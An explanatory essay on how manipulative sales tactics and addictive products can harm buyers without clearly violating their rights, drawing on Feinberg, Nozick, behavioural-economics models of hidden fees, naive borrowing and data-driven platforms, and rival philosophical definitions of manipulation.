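# Legal harm: how manipulation and addictive products can damage people without violating their rights

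## Harm, rights and consent: how they come apart

A sale can leave a buyer worse off even if nobody forced, robbed or provably deceived her. Legal harm here means a loss caused by someone who may have broken no law and breached no duty to the person who suffers it. The main examples are manipulative selling and the sale of addictive products. Philosophers disagree about whether such sales violate the buyer's rights, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as consent.

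Suppose three sellers each leave the same buyer $300 poorer, with nothing she wants in return. A thief steals the money from her bag while she looks at his stall. A fraudster sells her a necklace that he says is gold but knows is brass, and it is worthless to her. An opportunist sells her a kitchen machine that she never uses and cannot return. He describes it accurately, states the full price and makes no threat. But he has noticed from her past orders that she buys freely when she is tired and low, so he waits for such a night to make the offer.

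Müller (2020) wrote in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that many advertisers, marketers and online sellers "will use any legal means at their disposal", including exploiting behavioural biases and generating addiction.

Harm is a setback to a person's interests, whether or not anyone did wrong, so the three sellers harm the buyer equally. A seller wrongs her, or violates her rights, when he breaches a duty he owes to her in particular. Her right is a legal right if a court will enforce it. A moral right binds other people whether or not any law backs it. For example, a patient may have a moral right that her doctor keep her secrets even in a country with no privacy statute. Theft and fraud violate both legal and moral rights. The buyer has no obvious claim in court against the opportunist, though some consumer laws cover more conduct than the rules on fraud do. The dispute is over whether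 she has a moral claim against him.

Valid consent is agreement that is informed, free and competent enough to release the other party from a duty. Everyone has a duty not to take the buyer's $300, and only she can release them from it. The thief took the money without asking her. The fraudster got her agreement to buy gold, but sold her something else. The opportunist sold her exactly what she agreed to buy.

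### Harm with and without a wrong

The legal philosopher Feinberg (1986) gives the fullest treatment of these distinctions in *Harm to Self*, the third of four volumes on what the state may make criminal. He distinguishes harm as a setback to a person's interests, which implies no judgment of anyone's conduct, from harm as a wrong, which violates the person's rights.

Most serious crimes both set back the victim's interests and wrong the victim, but setbacks without a wrong are common. A bakery that opens across the road from an older one and bakes better bread may ruin the older bakery's owner without breaching any duty to him. Wrongs without a setback are rarer. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes a speaker who exaggerates the dangers of smoking to Sally so that she will not smoke. If the lie works, Sally's health benefits, so anyone who thinks the lie still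 wrongs her accepts that a person can be wronged without being harmed.

In criminal law, Feinberg counts an act as harming someone only if it both sets back their interests and wrongs them. The thief and the fraudster plainly harm their victims in this sense. The opportunist does so only if he wronged the buyer despite the buyer's consent.

An old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, holds that nobody wrongs a person by doing what she has consented to. Feinberg relies on it throughout, but *Consent to Harm* (2009), a chapter in *The Ethics of Consent*, asks whether we should accept it, and whether a person can consent to physical harm but not to violations of dignity.

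Feinberg describes consent as an act, done through words, a gesture or conduct that others understand as agreement, so a silent wish is not consent. Consent releases the person who receives it from a duty to refrain from something, whereas a promise creates a duty for the person who makes it. Consent also shifts responsibility, sometimes only in part. A gambler who loses a large bet did not want to lose, and his opponent was not acting on his behalf, but the gambler shares responsibility for the result because he accepted the risk.

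Suppose that a person's consent is voluntary but foolish, and the other party profits from it. Feinberg argues that the loser has given up his right to complain. The winner may still have acted wrongly, because exploiting another's rashness or foolishness is often wrong even when it "does not violate the other's right". He then has to answer to his own conscience and to the judgement of third parties, though not to the loser. To say that the winner behaved badly is therefore a weaker charge than to say that he wronged the loser, which requires an argument that the loser's consent was invalid.

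### When consent is good enough

Feinberg starts from an imaginary choice with no defect of any kind. A "perfectly voluntary choice" would meet five conditions:

- the chooser is competent, so not an infant, for instance, and not deluded;
- nobody coerces the chooser, and no hard bargainer presses an unequal position;
- the choice does not come from "more subtle manipulation", such as subliminal or post-hypnotic suggestion;
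- the choice does not come from ignorance or mistake about the facts or the likely consequences;
- no temporary condition distorts the choice, such as impulse, fatigue, a gripping mood, alcohol, pain or severe time pressure.

Hardly anyone makes a perfectly voluntary choice, and Feinberg does not require one. People with headaches take aspirin voluntarily despite the pain. If every false belief about consequences made a choice involuntary, nobody could call a gambler's bet voluntary until he had won.

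Joel Feinberg proposes a sliding standard, under which a choice has to be more voluntary the riskier the conduct is and the harder the harm is to reverse. A man who puts cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry needs a friendly word at most. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, a bystander must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing.

The opportunist's sale falls short of the ideal because the buyer was tired and low. But she can survive losing $300, so by the sliding standard her consent may well be voluntary enough. That could change if the stakes were larger. Feinberg thinks that a person with severe clinical depression probably cannot voluntarily choose to give away all his wealth, because the decision can wait and the depression distracts him from considerations he would normally take seriously. A low evening is a much milder condition, but an opportunist who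 took the buyer's life savings that same night, with an equally honest description, would have a far weaker claim to her consent. So the same selling method can violate a buyer's rights in a large sale without doing so in a small one.

The seller's knowledge matters too. Feinberg considers it unfair to punish someone who could not have known that the other party agreed because of threats or lies. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper who happens to be open at midnight can plead ignorance of customers' moods, but a seller who chose that hour for its effect on customers has no such excuse.

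### Voluntary exchange as respect for rights

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* lists the rights this state protects as life, liberty, property and contract. Such a state may not ban activities for people's own good.

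This rests on a historical theory of justice. Under that theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, or justly received from someone entitled to it, and a further principle covers the correction of past injustices. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just, as whatever follows from true premises by valid reasoning is true. The steps must actually have taken place. Nozick points out that a thief isn't entitled to stolen money merely because his victims could have given it to him. So to judge whether anyone treated the buyer unjustly, Nozick needs to know how she came to have less money, since her final balance is $300 lower in each case.

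Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, whose contract gives him 25 cents from each home ticket. One million people come in a season, so he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else. Nozick challenges those who favour a fixed pattern of distribution to say what is unjust about this, given that the spectators started with fair shares and paid cheerfully.

Nozick treats voluntary exchange and gifts as just transfers and fraud as unjust, but he does not state the full principle of just transfer. On the plainest reading, the opportunist's sale is just, since he used no force and told no lie. Nozick's account of voluntary action supports this reading, because it holds that an unpleasant alternative does not by itself make a choice involuntary. Nozick gives the example of a worker, Z, who must take a job or starve. Z still chooses voluntarily, he argues, provided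 that the people whose actions shaped Z's options all acted voluntarily and within their rights.

This account is weak on manipulation because it makes the voluntariness of a choice depend on what rights other people have, so it cannot be used to discover those rights. If the buyer has a moral right that sellers not prey on her weak moments, the opportunist violated it and her purchase was to that extent not voluntary; otherwise it was voluntary. Nozick's examples do not show whether she has this right, because they concern people with few options and clear heads. The buyer had every option, including closing the page, but her judgement was impaired. An answer would have to come from a theory of the moral basis of individual rights, and Nozick acknowledges that he does not offer a precise one.

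### The argument that trade benefits both sides

Nozick defends exchange on the basis of rights, so his defence would hold even if many exchanges turned out badly. Economists more often defend exchange on the grounds that it benefits both sides, since people trade when they prefer what they will get to what they will give up. Suppose a coat is worth $60 to its owner and $120 to a customer. At a price of $90, each gains $30 in value by their own reckoning, and either could have refused a worse deal.

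Inferring that both parties gained from an exchange because both agreed to it requires three assumptions: each knows her own interests, has adequate information about what she is giving and getting, and acts on her own judgement. "Gained" here refers to the gain that the parties could reasonably expect. Someone who buys an umbrella before a dry month has wasted a little money, even though all three assumptions held.

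The argument starts from an agreement. In theft there is none, and in fraud the victim agrees but is misinformed. The opportunist's buyer knew the machine and the price, but she would have refused at noon. Her agreement is therefore poor evidence that she gained, even if it was enough to release the seller from his duty. So a sale can respect the buyer's rights, as Nozick understands them, and still fail to benefit her.

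Some of Nozick's own remarks allow for a gap between what people pay for and what does them good. He observes that people in a capitalist society often transfer holdings to others according to how much they *perceive* those others as benefiting them. He grants that we would find it disturbing if people's reasons for such transfers were always irrational or arbitrary. He also says that the market creates large incentives to provide "things we will want to pay for". Such things usually do people good, but sellers earn money from them even when they don't.

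### Kinds of influence, and addiction

Four words for influence need separate meanings:

- Persuasion, when it is rational, gives a person honest reasons and evidence that she can weigh.
- Deception leads her to believe something that the deceiver takes to be false.
- Coercion uses force, or a threat that makes refusal costly.
- Manipulation bypasses or misuses her reasoning without force, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.

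The opportunist waits for the buyer's weakness but does not cause it. He neither deceives nor coerces the buyer, and he offers no new reason to want the machine. His conduct fits the broad description of manipulation, but it fits less well into Feinberg's table. The examples of manipulation there involve planting an influence in someone's mind, and the table lists fatigue and low mood under a separate heading.

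Addiction is a condition in which past use of a product increases the desire for more and makes it hard to stop, often even when the user wants to. Feinberg describes it as an extremely powerful habit with a biochemical base, which a person may be unable to break without professional help. This is a philosopher's description rather than a clinical test, and the biochemical part fits drugs better than games or gambling. Feinberg adds that a habitual smoker may attribute his smoking to enjoyment when he mainly enjoys the relief from the pain of going without.

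Addictive products raise the problem of consent at the first purchase, because the decision to begin may be almost impossible to reverse. A person who does not know that a drug is addictive, or who believes he won't become addicted, has not chosen voluntarily enough by Feinberg's standard. The same may be true of someone who can recite the risk but only dimly understands it. If a buyer fully understands the danger and still wants the drug, Feinberg accepts that his choice is voluntary, however destructive it is.

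### What counts as being worse off

All of this assumes we can tell when a person's life goes worse. Philosophers have three main accounts of welfare, on which it depends on whether she gets what she prefers, how her life feels to her, or whether she has objective goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, even if she doesn't want them. Feinberg describes a person's good as the harmonious advancement of all his interests, so a purchase that serves one interest at the expense of the rest can still leave him worse off.

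The accounts can disagree about addiction. Feinberg imagines a wealthy heroin user who never wants to stop and whose life is short but intensely pleasant throughout. He gets what he prefers, but on an account based on felt experience, his pleasure must be weighed against the years he loses, and on one based on objective goods, he has probably done badly. The accounts disagree less about the kitchen machine. The buyer's considered preference was to keep her money, the machine gave her no enjoyment, and $300 would have bought something more useful to her than an appliance she never switched on.

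## How a voluntary sale can leave the buyer worse off

Economists who study consumer mistakes ask how much buyers lose when they are poorly informed or not thinking clearly, who collects the money, and whether competition from other sellers would end these losses.

### A model of the buyer's mistake

Let v be a product's true value to a buyer, meaning the most she would pay if she understood it fully and judged it with a clear head. Let p be the price. A buyer who makes no mistake buys when v is at least p and gains v − p. If she overrates the product by an amount b, she buys when v + b is at least p. She then loses p − v if she buys when v is below p.

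A flattering advertisement, a fee in the small print or a bad mood can produce b, the amount by which a buyer overestimates what a purchase is worth to her. Sometimes she overlooks a cost that she will bear later, such as a hangover. Economists call such a cost an internality, by analogy with an externality, which falls on other people. The kitchen machine was worth nothing to its buyer (v = 0) and the price was $300, so b was at least $300 on the night of the sale and less than that at noon.

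Suppose that a product sells for 10 and costs nothing to make, and that five people all overrate it by 4.

| True value (v) | Perceived value (v + 4) | Buys without the mistake | Buys with the mistake | Gain or loss with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18 | yes | yes | +4 |
| 11 | 15 | yes | yes | +1 |
| 8 | 12 | no | yes | −2 |
| 7 | 11 | no | yes | −3 |
| 3 | 7 | no | no | 0 |

Without the mistake, two people buy, the seller receives 20 and the buyers gain 5 in total. The mistake leads two more people to buy, which raises the seller's revenue to 40 but reduces the buyers' total gain to zero, because the two new buyers lose as much as the first two gain. The person with a true value of 3 overrates the product as much as anyone, but he loses nothing because he still doesn't buy.

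So far the price has stayed at 10, but a seller who knows his customers will choose a more profitable one. If nobody made a mistake, his best price would be 7, which would bring in four buyers and 28 in revenue. With the mistake, he can charge 11, keep the same four buyers and take in 44. Each of them now pays 4 more, including the one with a true value of 14, whose purchase is sensible at either price. Together, the buyers go from a gain of 12 to a loss of 4.

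In that case the seller gains everything the buyers lose. With production costs, part of that loss goes to no one. If each item cost 9 to make and sold for 10, the two mistaken sales would use 18 in resources to produce things worth 8 and 7. The seller's profit would rise from 2 to 4 while the buyers' gain would fall from 5 to zero, a net loss of 3.

Buyers can also underrate a product and miss out on something that would have helped them, but the seller has a strong incentive to correct them.

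### Why rivals may not expose the trick

In *Phishing for Phools*, Akerlof and Shiller (2015) argue that sellers will systematically exploit people's psychological weaknesses and ignorance as long as it is profitable. They attribute this to competition rather than to unusually wicked sellers, writing that competitive markets "by their very nature spawn deception and trickery" (quoted in the Star Tribune's review). In the example of the five buyers, a shopkeeper who corrects his customers' mistake at a price of 10 gives up half his revenue, so a competitor who leaves it uncorrected can outbid him for the premises.

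This explains why exploitative sellers survive, but not why an honest rival can't take their customers by exposing them. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that manufacturers would compete this way, by charging more for equipment and less for parts and repairs, and advertising the lower total.

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why the rival may fail. In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests compare room rates but forget about parking, phone calls and room service, on which each guest later spends $20. These extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the room rate down to $80, at which Hilton breaks even.

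A rival called Transparent now charges $100 with all extras free, and warns everyone about Hilton. A guest who hears the warning can pay Transparent $100, or take Hilton's room for $80 and avoid the extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking. If she would pay $10 to avoid this inconvenience, staying at Hilton is equivalent to paying $90, so she stays there. Transparent's warning helps Hilton's guests save money but wins Transparent no customers. Hilton loses too, since it now gets $80 for a $100 room. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Teaching a customer to avoid a mistake makes her less profitable to every firm, so no firm has a reason to teach her.

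A hotel that hides its extras collects $20 from each guest who is unaware of them and nothing from the others. A hotel that advertises them at $10 collects $10 from every guest, because avoiding them would cost guests at least as much. Hiding the extras is therefore more profitable when more than half of the guests are unaware. In general, the unaware share must exceed e/P, where e is the cost of avoiding the extra and P is the most the firm can charge for it.

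Suppose three quarters of the guests are unaware. The room rate then settles at $85. An unaware guest pays $105 in total, while an aware one pays $85 and puts up with $10 of inconvenience. The unaware guests subsidise the others, and the inconvenience is pure waste because the extras cost nothing to supply.

If every guest is unaware, however, each pays $80 plus $20, which is exactly what the room costs to provide. Competition has lowered the room rate by the amount of the hidden charge. This limits how much sellers can gain from a mistake all their customers make, but it does not protect people who should not have bought at all. A guest who values the whole stay at $90 takes the room because it seems to cost $80, pays $100 and loses $10. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2015), in *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market*, call this a participation distortion and argue from a simple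 calibration that it "may be massive" in American credit cards.

Customers learn about add-on fees over time, but new customers keep arriving, experienced ones forget, and firms invent new charges. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer of these fees the longer they stay with a bank, and they expect each fee to be hidden and expensive at first, then cheaper once people know about it.

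### Contracts for people who misjudge themselves

A buyer may read every term of a contract and still misjudge her own future behaviour. In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010), Heidhues and Kőszegi study borrowers with present bias, who give extra weight to the present and so depart from their earlier plans.

In one model, a borrower repays a loan in two instalments, one early and one late. When she signs, she gives both instalments equal weight. When the early one falls due, she counts the late one at only a fraction β of its real burden. A sophisticated borrower knows her β, while a naive borrower overestimates it and so expects to have more self-control than she will.

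Lenders compete for naive borrowers by offering a contract with very cheap terms for early repayment and a large penalty for postponing. A naive borrower chooses it for the cheap terms because she expects to repay early, but when the time comes she postpones and pays the penalty.

A simple case of their formulas shows roughly how large the loss is. Let the burden of repaying x thousand dollars be x²/2, so that doubling an instalment quadruples its burden, and let β be one third. Suppose also that lenders pay no interest on their own funds and make no profit.

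- The sophisticated borrower takes 2 and repays 1 early and 1 late. Her total burden is 1, so she gains 1.
- The naive borrower takes 4 and expects to settle the debt with a single early payment of 2. That would be a burden of 2, leaving her with a gain of 2.
- In fact she repays 1 early and 3 late. Her burden is 0.5 plus 4.5, so she loses 1. She would have done better not to borrow.

A β of one third is a strong bias, chosen to give round numbers. With a β of one half she would gain 0.5, still only half of what the sophisticated borrower gains. Surprisingly, the loss hardly depends on how naive she is. Someone who overrates her self-control only slightly gets the same contract and does just as badly, because lenders set the penalty at a level where she will misjudge whether she'll pay it.

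No one gains what the borrower loses. The lender advances 4 and collects 4, so her loss comes from borrowing too much and repaying unevenly. Competition does not correct the cheap terms or the penalty, since a monopolist would offer the same repayment options and change only the size of the loan. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that a ban on large penalties for small delays can make borrowers better off. Lenders would lend less, as opponents of such bans warn, but in the model this benefits people who had been borrowing too much.

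More competition can make consumers worse off. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) describes consumers who keep putting off a switch to a cheaper supplier. It finds that when more firms enter, or when firms market more intensively, these consumers receive switching offers more often. They can then more easily ignore today's offer in the belief that another will come, and prices may rise.

### What a platform can do with data

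In the hotel and credit models, firms exploit mistakes without knowing much about any particular customer. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, ask what changes when an online platform has data on millions of people. Their answer depends on "glossiness", their term for whatever temporarily makes a product look better than it is. Their example is mobile games such as *Candy Crush*, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and often let them succeed early on.

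Each product in the model is either good, and worth 1 to the user, or bad, and worth 0. The user can't tell which at first, but learns by using it. A good product never disappoints her. A bad product without gloss eventually does, and she then knows it is bad. Gloss hides a bad product's flaws until it wears off. She knows that gloss exists and revises her estimate sensibly, so each time a product doesn't disappoint her, she thinks it more likely to be good. The platform chooses which product to offer and charges her exactly what she thinks it is worth.

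As long as the platform knows no more than the buyer does, her estimates of what products are worth are right on average and she breaks even. Then the platform acquires data on similar users, from which it learns which products look better than they are to someone like her. She does not realise that the platform knows this.

Suppose the buyer gives products A and B each a 60 per cent chance of being good, and half of all bad products start out glossy. The data show that A is glossy and B is not. In the model only bad products are glossy, so A must be bad. B's chance of being good rises to 75 per cent, because half of all bad products would have been glossy. She will still pay 0.60 for either.

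If gloss fades quickly, A will soon disappoint the buyer and stop selling, so the platform is better off offering B. She pays 0.60 for something worth 0.75 on average, and so benefits from the data. If gloss lasts, the platform offers A because it is safer to sell. A won't disappoint her for a long time, whereas B has a one in four chance of being bad and may disappoint her soon. She pays 0.60 for something worthless, and then pays more because she takes the lack of bad news as a good sign.

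In the general case, gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. The data raise users' welfare when ρ is high enough and reduce it when ρ is low enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases, so high profits do not show whether the data help or harm users.

A larger range of products can add to the harm, because each additional product gives the platform another chance to find a glossy one. In standard theory, extra choice never hurts a buyer, who can always ignore it. A larger range adds to the harm only if gloss fades slowly, the platform already has enough products to choose from, and the user sees little difference between them beforehand.

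The harm also depends on the user not knowing what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a fully rational user could treat any offer other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then not use its data. Such suspicion would protect her from A when gloss lasts, but she would also lose the help with B when gloss fades quickly. Their model is purely theoretical, and they leave open whether people would stay unsuspecting as they got used to such platforms.

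Sellers can also use data to choose when to make an offer. *The dark side of artificial intelligence* (2022), a post from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, summarises a model in which a platform detects "prime vulnerability moments" and sends advertisements for products that users then buy on impulse, even if the products are poor. This applies the kitchen-machine salesman's method to all the platform's users. The post adds that outsiders struggle to tell such an offer from an honest recommendation, since both respond to the user's behaviour.

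Sellers may also learn who is prone to mistakes. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (2017), Heidhues and Kőszegi find that the effect of this knowledge on total welfare differs between markets. Lenders who can identify naive borrowers lend them even more, which usually increases waste. If mobile phone companies that charge heavily for extra minutes can identify careful customers, they can stop charging them for those minutes. These customers then no longer have to cut calls short, which may reduce waste. Car dealers who sell useless rust-proofing behave the same way whether or not they can identify naive customers, because only naive customers buy it. Even when waste falls, naive customers may not gain, because the phone company can charge them more once it knows who they are.

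### How to tell a mistake from a preference

All these models take v as given, but nobody can observe it. An outsider can see that someone paid 10 for a product, but not whether it was worth 14 or 7 to her.

Akerlof and Shiller distinguish people's genuine wants from those of a "monkey on the shoulder", and they think that some decisions are so bad that nobody could possibly want them. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies in *A Phool and His Money* that people disagree, sometimes violently, about which decisions those are. Akerlof and Shiller regard it as a trap when supermarkets put milk at the back so that customers walk past the sweets, but Tabarrok says that he goes to the shop for novelty and is disappointed if he comes home without an unexpected purchase. A loan that is a mistake for one borrower can also rescue another, and he cites research which found that payday loans helped people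 keep their homes after natural disasters.

Researchers can estimate b by comparing the choices of informed and uninformed buyers. In the five-buyer example, the seller can charge up to 11 and still sell to four people. If all five knew the truth, the seller could charge at most 7 and still sell to four, so b is 4. Where no experiment is possible, researchers can compare experts with everyone else, for instance by checking whether pharmacists pay extra for a branded painkiller when a cheaper one has the same active ingredient.

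This works only if the two groups want the same things. Pharmacists may differ from other shoppers in income or in their trust in medicines. A warning may also frighten people instead of informing them, in which case their choices understate v. Information does little for people who struggle with self-control, such as a smoker who knows the risks but still smokes.

Later regret is more direct evidence because it comes from the buyer herself, but people also regret reasonable choices that turned out badly. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking many buyers in advance how they will use a product and comparing the answers with what they do, since bad luck should roughly average out across a large group. If most borrowers expect to repay within a month and few do, they probably misjudged themselves. More seriously, regret can be missing where the harm is greatest. In the platform model,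 a user whose product stays glossy for years gets no bad news about it and so has nothing to regret. A hotel guest who never adds up her bill may not regret her spending either.

Some people pay to restrict their own future choices, such as by locking away their savings. People without a self-control problem would rarely want this, so the demand suggests that some people expect to choose badly later. But only people who know they have the problem seek such restrictions. In the credit model, the naive borrower turns down the binding contract that would have served her best because another lender offers better terms and an option to postpone repayment, which she thinks she won't use.

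Commitment also shows that a person is divided, but not which side is right. Tabarrok questions what is wrong with the impulsive side, since a little misbehaviour is part of a good life. Heidhues and Kőszegi side with the earlier self because they think one week's temptation should not outweigh the judgement of all the weeks before it. In their model, the choice between the two matters less than one might expect, because the naive borrower takes on so much debt that she is worse off than the sophisticated one even by the standards of her later, impatient self.

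When none of these tests is available, the same behaviour may support opposite conclusions. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* gives the example of a bank without competitors that charges every customer 50 cents per dollar overdrawn. At any given fee, a quarter of the customers overdraw by $2 more than the rest, and the bank now learns who they are. If they overdraw because they value the convenience, the bank does best to abolish the overdraft fee and charge them more for the account, and total welfare rises. If the extra $2 is an oversight, caused by badly timed bills, they won't pay more for the account. The bank instead raises their overdraft fee to $2 per dollar, so the oversight costs each of them $4 instead of $1.

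An overdraft looks the same whether the customer valued it or did not see the fee coming, but the fees would differ, most clearly if banks competed. Competing banks would cut the fee to cost in the first case and leave it high in the second. A high fee that persists among many banks is therefore some evidence that customers are making mistakes. It is not conclusive, because add-on prices can also be high when prices are hard to compare or when firms cannot commit to a price in advance.

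Those explanations do not account for sellers who deliberately hide a price. Gabaix and Laibson found that on Hewlett-Packard's website, it took more clicks to get from a printer's home page to the cost of printing than to any other information about the printer. Customers who thought it through would assume a hidden price was high, so hiding it is profitable only if enough customers don't think it through.

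## What manipulation does to a choice, and whether it violates a right

Philosophers' accounts of what makes an influence manipulative affect whether the kitchen-machine buyer has a moral claim against the seller. Three cases help to compare them:

- An online shop offers a mattress for $300 beside a clock that counts down from ten minutes, and the buyer hurries to pay. The price was never going to rise, and the clock restarts whenever it reaches zero.
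- The kitchen-machine seller makes his accurate offer on an evening when he expects the buyer to be tired and low.
- A cigarette packet carries an accurate photograph of a diseased lung. It frightens a smoker who already knows the risks.

In the ordinary sense of the word, the clock is plainly manipulative and the photograph is not obviously so. The timed advert is harder to classify, though the seller relies on a weakness in the buyer and does not tell her so. The main accounts of manipulation give these verdicts:

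| Manipulation is influence that ... | False clock | Timed advert | Frightening photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| bypasses reasoning altogether | no | no | no |
| works by any non-rational means | yes | yes | yes |
| induces faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | yes | unclear | no |
| stays hidden from the person | depends on the clock | yes | no |
| fails to respect her capacity for reflective choice | yes | yes | unclear |

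### What each account gets wrong

People can deliberate about a choice and still be manipulated. The mattress buyer reasons that the price will rise in ten minutes, that she wants the mattress, and that she should therefore buy it now. Her reasoning is valid, but the shop has supplied a false premise. The kitchen-machine buyer also thinks about her purchase, though not clearly. People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that describes neither sale, because it covers only influences that produce behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does.

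A looser version treats any non-rational influence as manipulation. This includes both sales and also the photograph, which tells the smoker nothing new and works through fear. The philosopher Robert Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) that it would also include dressing up for a job interview, since one smart outfit is little evidence of what a candidate is like day to day. The photograph may be acceptable if some appeals to emotion count as rational, but deciding which ones do is close to the original question.

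In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulating someone as trying to move her further from certain standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and direct her attention to what matters most.

The clock is manipulative by this test because the shop wants the buyer to believe something false. The photograph is not, because fear is a fitting response to a real danger and lung disease is relevant to the decision whether to smoke. A photograph that exaggerated the danger would be manipulative even if it saved the smoker's life.

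The account is least clear about the timed advert. In Noggle's example, Jack reminds his partner Jill that she may lose her job so that anxiety will make her give in about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack causes the anxiety he exploits, whereas the kitchen-machine seller is more like someone who waits until Jill is already anxious and then mentions the holidays. Noggle counts temptation as manipulation, so the seller manipulates the buyer if he tempts her to spend money she believes she should keep. But if her low mood leads her to judge sincerely that the machine is worth $300, her desire matches her belief, and he has only made an accurate offer.

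Philosophers who take this approach also disagree about whose standards determine whether a reason is bad. Suppose the seller believes that kitchen machines cheer people up. He is not manipulating anyone if manipulation means offering a reason he himself considers bad, but he may be if it means offering a reason that is in fact bad.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This definition fits the timed advert well, since the buyer has no idea why the offer came that evening and no easy way to find out. It excludes the photograph, whose purpose is obvious. It is harder to apply to the clock. A buyer could expose a crude clock by waiting ten minutes, but not one that restarts only for new visitors. It would be odd if only the shop with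 the second kind of clock manipulated its customers, since both shops tell the same lie.

Some manipulation is open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants or how he hopes to get it. A shopper may suspect that a countdown clock is fake and still feel hurried by it.

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The definition applies whether or not the influence is hidden. It covers the clock, which cuts reflection short, and the timed advert, which arrives when the buyer is least able to reflect. The photograph is harder to classify, because it works by alarming the smoker rather than by giving her something new to think about. One could reply that it respects her capacity for choice, since what it shows is true and she can put the packet down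 and think. But that depends on what respect requires, which the definition does not specify. The definition also does not settle by itself whether an honest deadline is manipulative, since a sale that really ends at midnight hurries people but also gives them a real reason to hurry.

Software complicates all of these accounts. Suppose nobody at a shop decides to target unhappy customers, but a program tries different times of day for each customer and keeps those that sell most. It might settle on evenings when a customer feels low, without anyone knowing why those times work. Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to lead someone astray, which is missing here. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't care whether his method reveals good reasons to the person influenced. On that view, the shop's owner can manipulate customers through carelessness. This seems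 right for an owner who tells a program to maximise sales and never checks how, since he could have foreseen that it might find people's weak moments.

### Whether manipulated consent releases the seller

The simplest argument that manipulation violates rights is that it can invalidate consent. This argument needs no special right against manipulation. If the false clock invalidated the mattress buyer's consent, the shop took $300 without permission, as a thief would. Many medical ethicists already hold that manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent to treatment.

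This argument avoids the circularity in Nozick's account, because we can check whether a buyer's choice met Feinberg's conditions for voluntariness without first deciding what rights she has against sellers.

The shop can reply that she received the mattress she agreed to buy, at the price she agreed to pay. The fraudster with the brass necklace lied about the goods, while the clock misled her only about the future price. But the false deadline was her reason for buying at once, and the shop displayed it for that purpose. Suppose a surgeon falsely tells a patient that he will have to wait a year for an operation unless he has it today, and the patient agrees without seeking a second opinion. He gets the operation he agreed to, but his consent is still defective.

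How much the deception harms a buyer is a separate matter from whether it wrongs her. If she values the mattress at $350 and would have found it elsewhere for $250, she gains $50 from her purchase but would have gained $100 without the clock. Another customer, who would have paid $300 anyway, loses nothing. The shop deceived both for the same purpose, so if deception wrongs the first customer, it also wrongs the second.

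However, the argument is implausible when applied to every manipulated sale. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), an unpublished reply to the philosopher Sophie Gibert, describes one of her examples. A saleswoman shows a customer suits before sweaters and ties, so that the high prices of the suits will make him willing to pay more for the rest. Many accounts count this as manipulation, but it is hard to believe that the shop has therefore taken his money without permission, since he knew what he was buying and what it cost.

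So manipulation invalidates consent only when it impairs the decision enough, and the threshold depends on what is at stake, as in Feinberg's sliding standard. The kitchen-machine buyer's consent is probably still valid because the price was modest and the description true. The mattress cost the same, but its seller created the false belief on which the buyer acted. A seller who creates a defect in someone's consent has a weaker claim to rely on that consent than one who finds the defect already there.

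Sarah Buss raises a broader objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. She argues that manipulation does not undermine a person's autonomy, because it does not take away her choice and usually depends on her making one. Her opponents reply that someone with false information can still choose but is less able to achieve her aims. This reply works well for the mattress buyer, who was trying to save money and acted on a false belief about prices, but it barely applies to the kitchen-machine buyer, who had accurate information and misjudged it.

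In a seminar abstract, the philosopher Vallentyne proposes that whether an act infringes a person's rights depends on her actual valid consent, on what she would have consented to, and on how the act affects her interests. This helps when actual consent is doubtful. The kitchen-machine buyer would have refused with a clear head, and the sale set back her interests. The man with the sweater might have bought it anyway and may be pleased with it. Her complaint is therefore stronger than his on this account, even though both sellers told the truth. But the account also makes a seller's duties depend on facts about the buyer that the seller may have no way of knowing.

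### A right not to be manipulated

The argument from consent applies only when the manipulator gets something he needed permission to take. It cannot explain what is wrong with a false countdown clock that leads to no sale, or with manipulating a friend into changing her holiday plans. A right against manipulation itself would cover these cases.

*Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) defends a right not to be manipulated on Kantian and welfarist grounds. The Kantian argument is that manipulation, like lying, deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist argument is that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so they tend to do worse when outsiders' choices replace their own.

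The welfarist ground is weaker when the outsider knows more, as the platform does in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. In that model, the platform's knowledge helps users only when helping them is also profitable. The welfarist case against sellers therefore depends on their interests as well as their ignorance.

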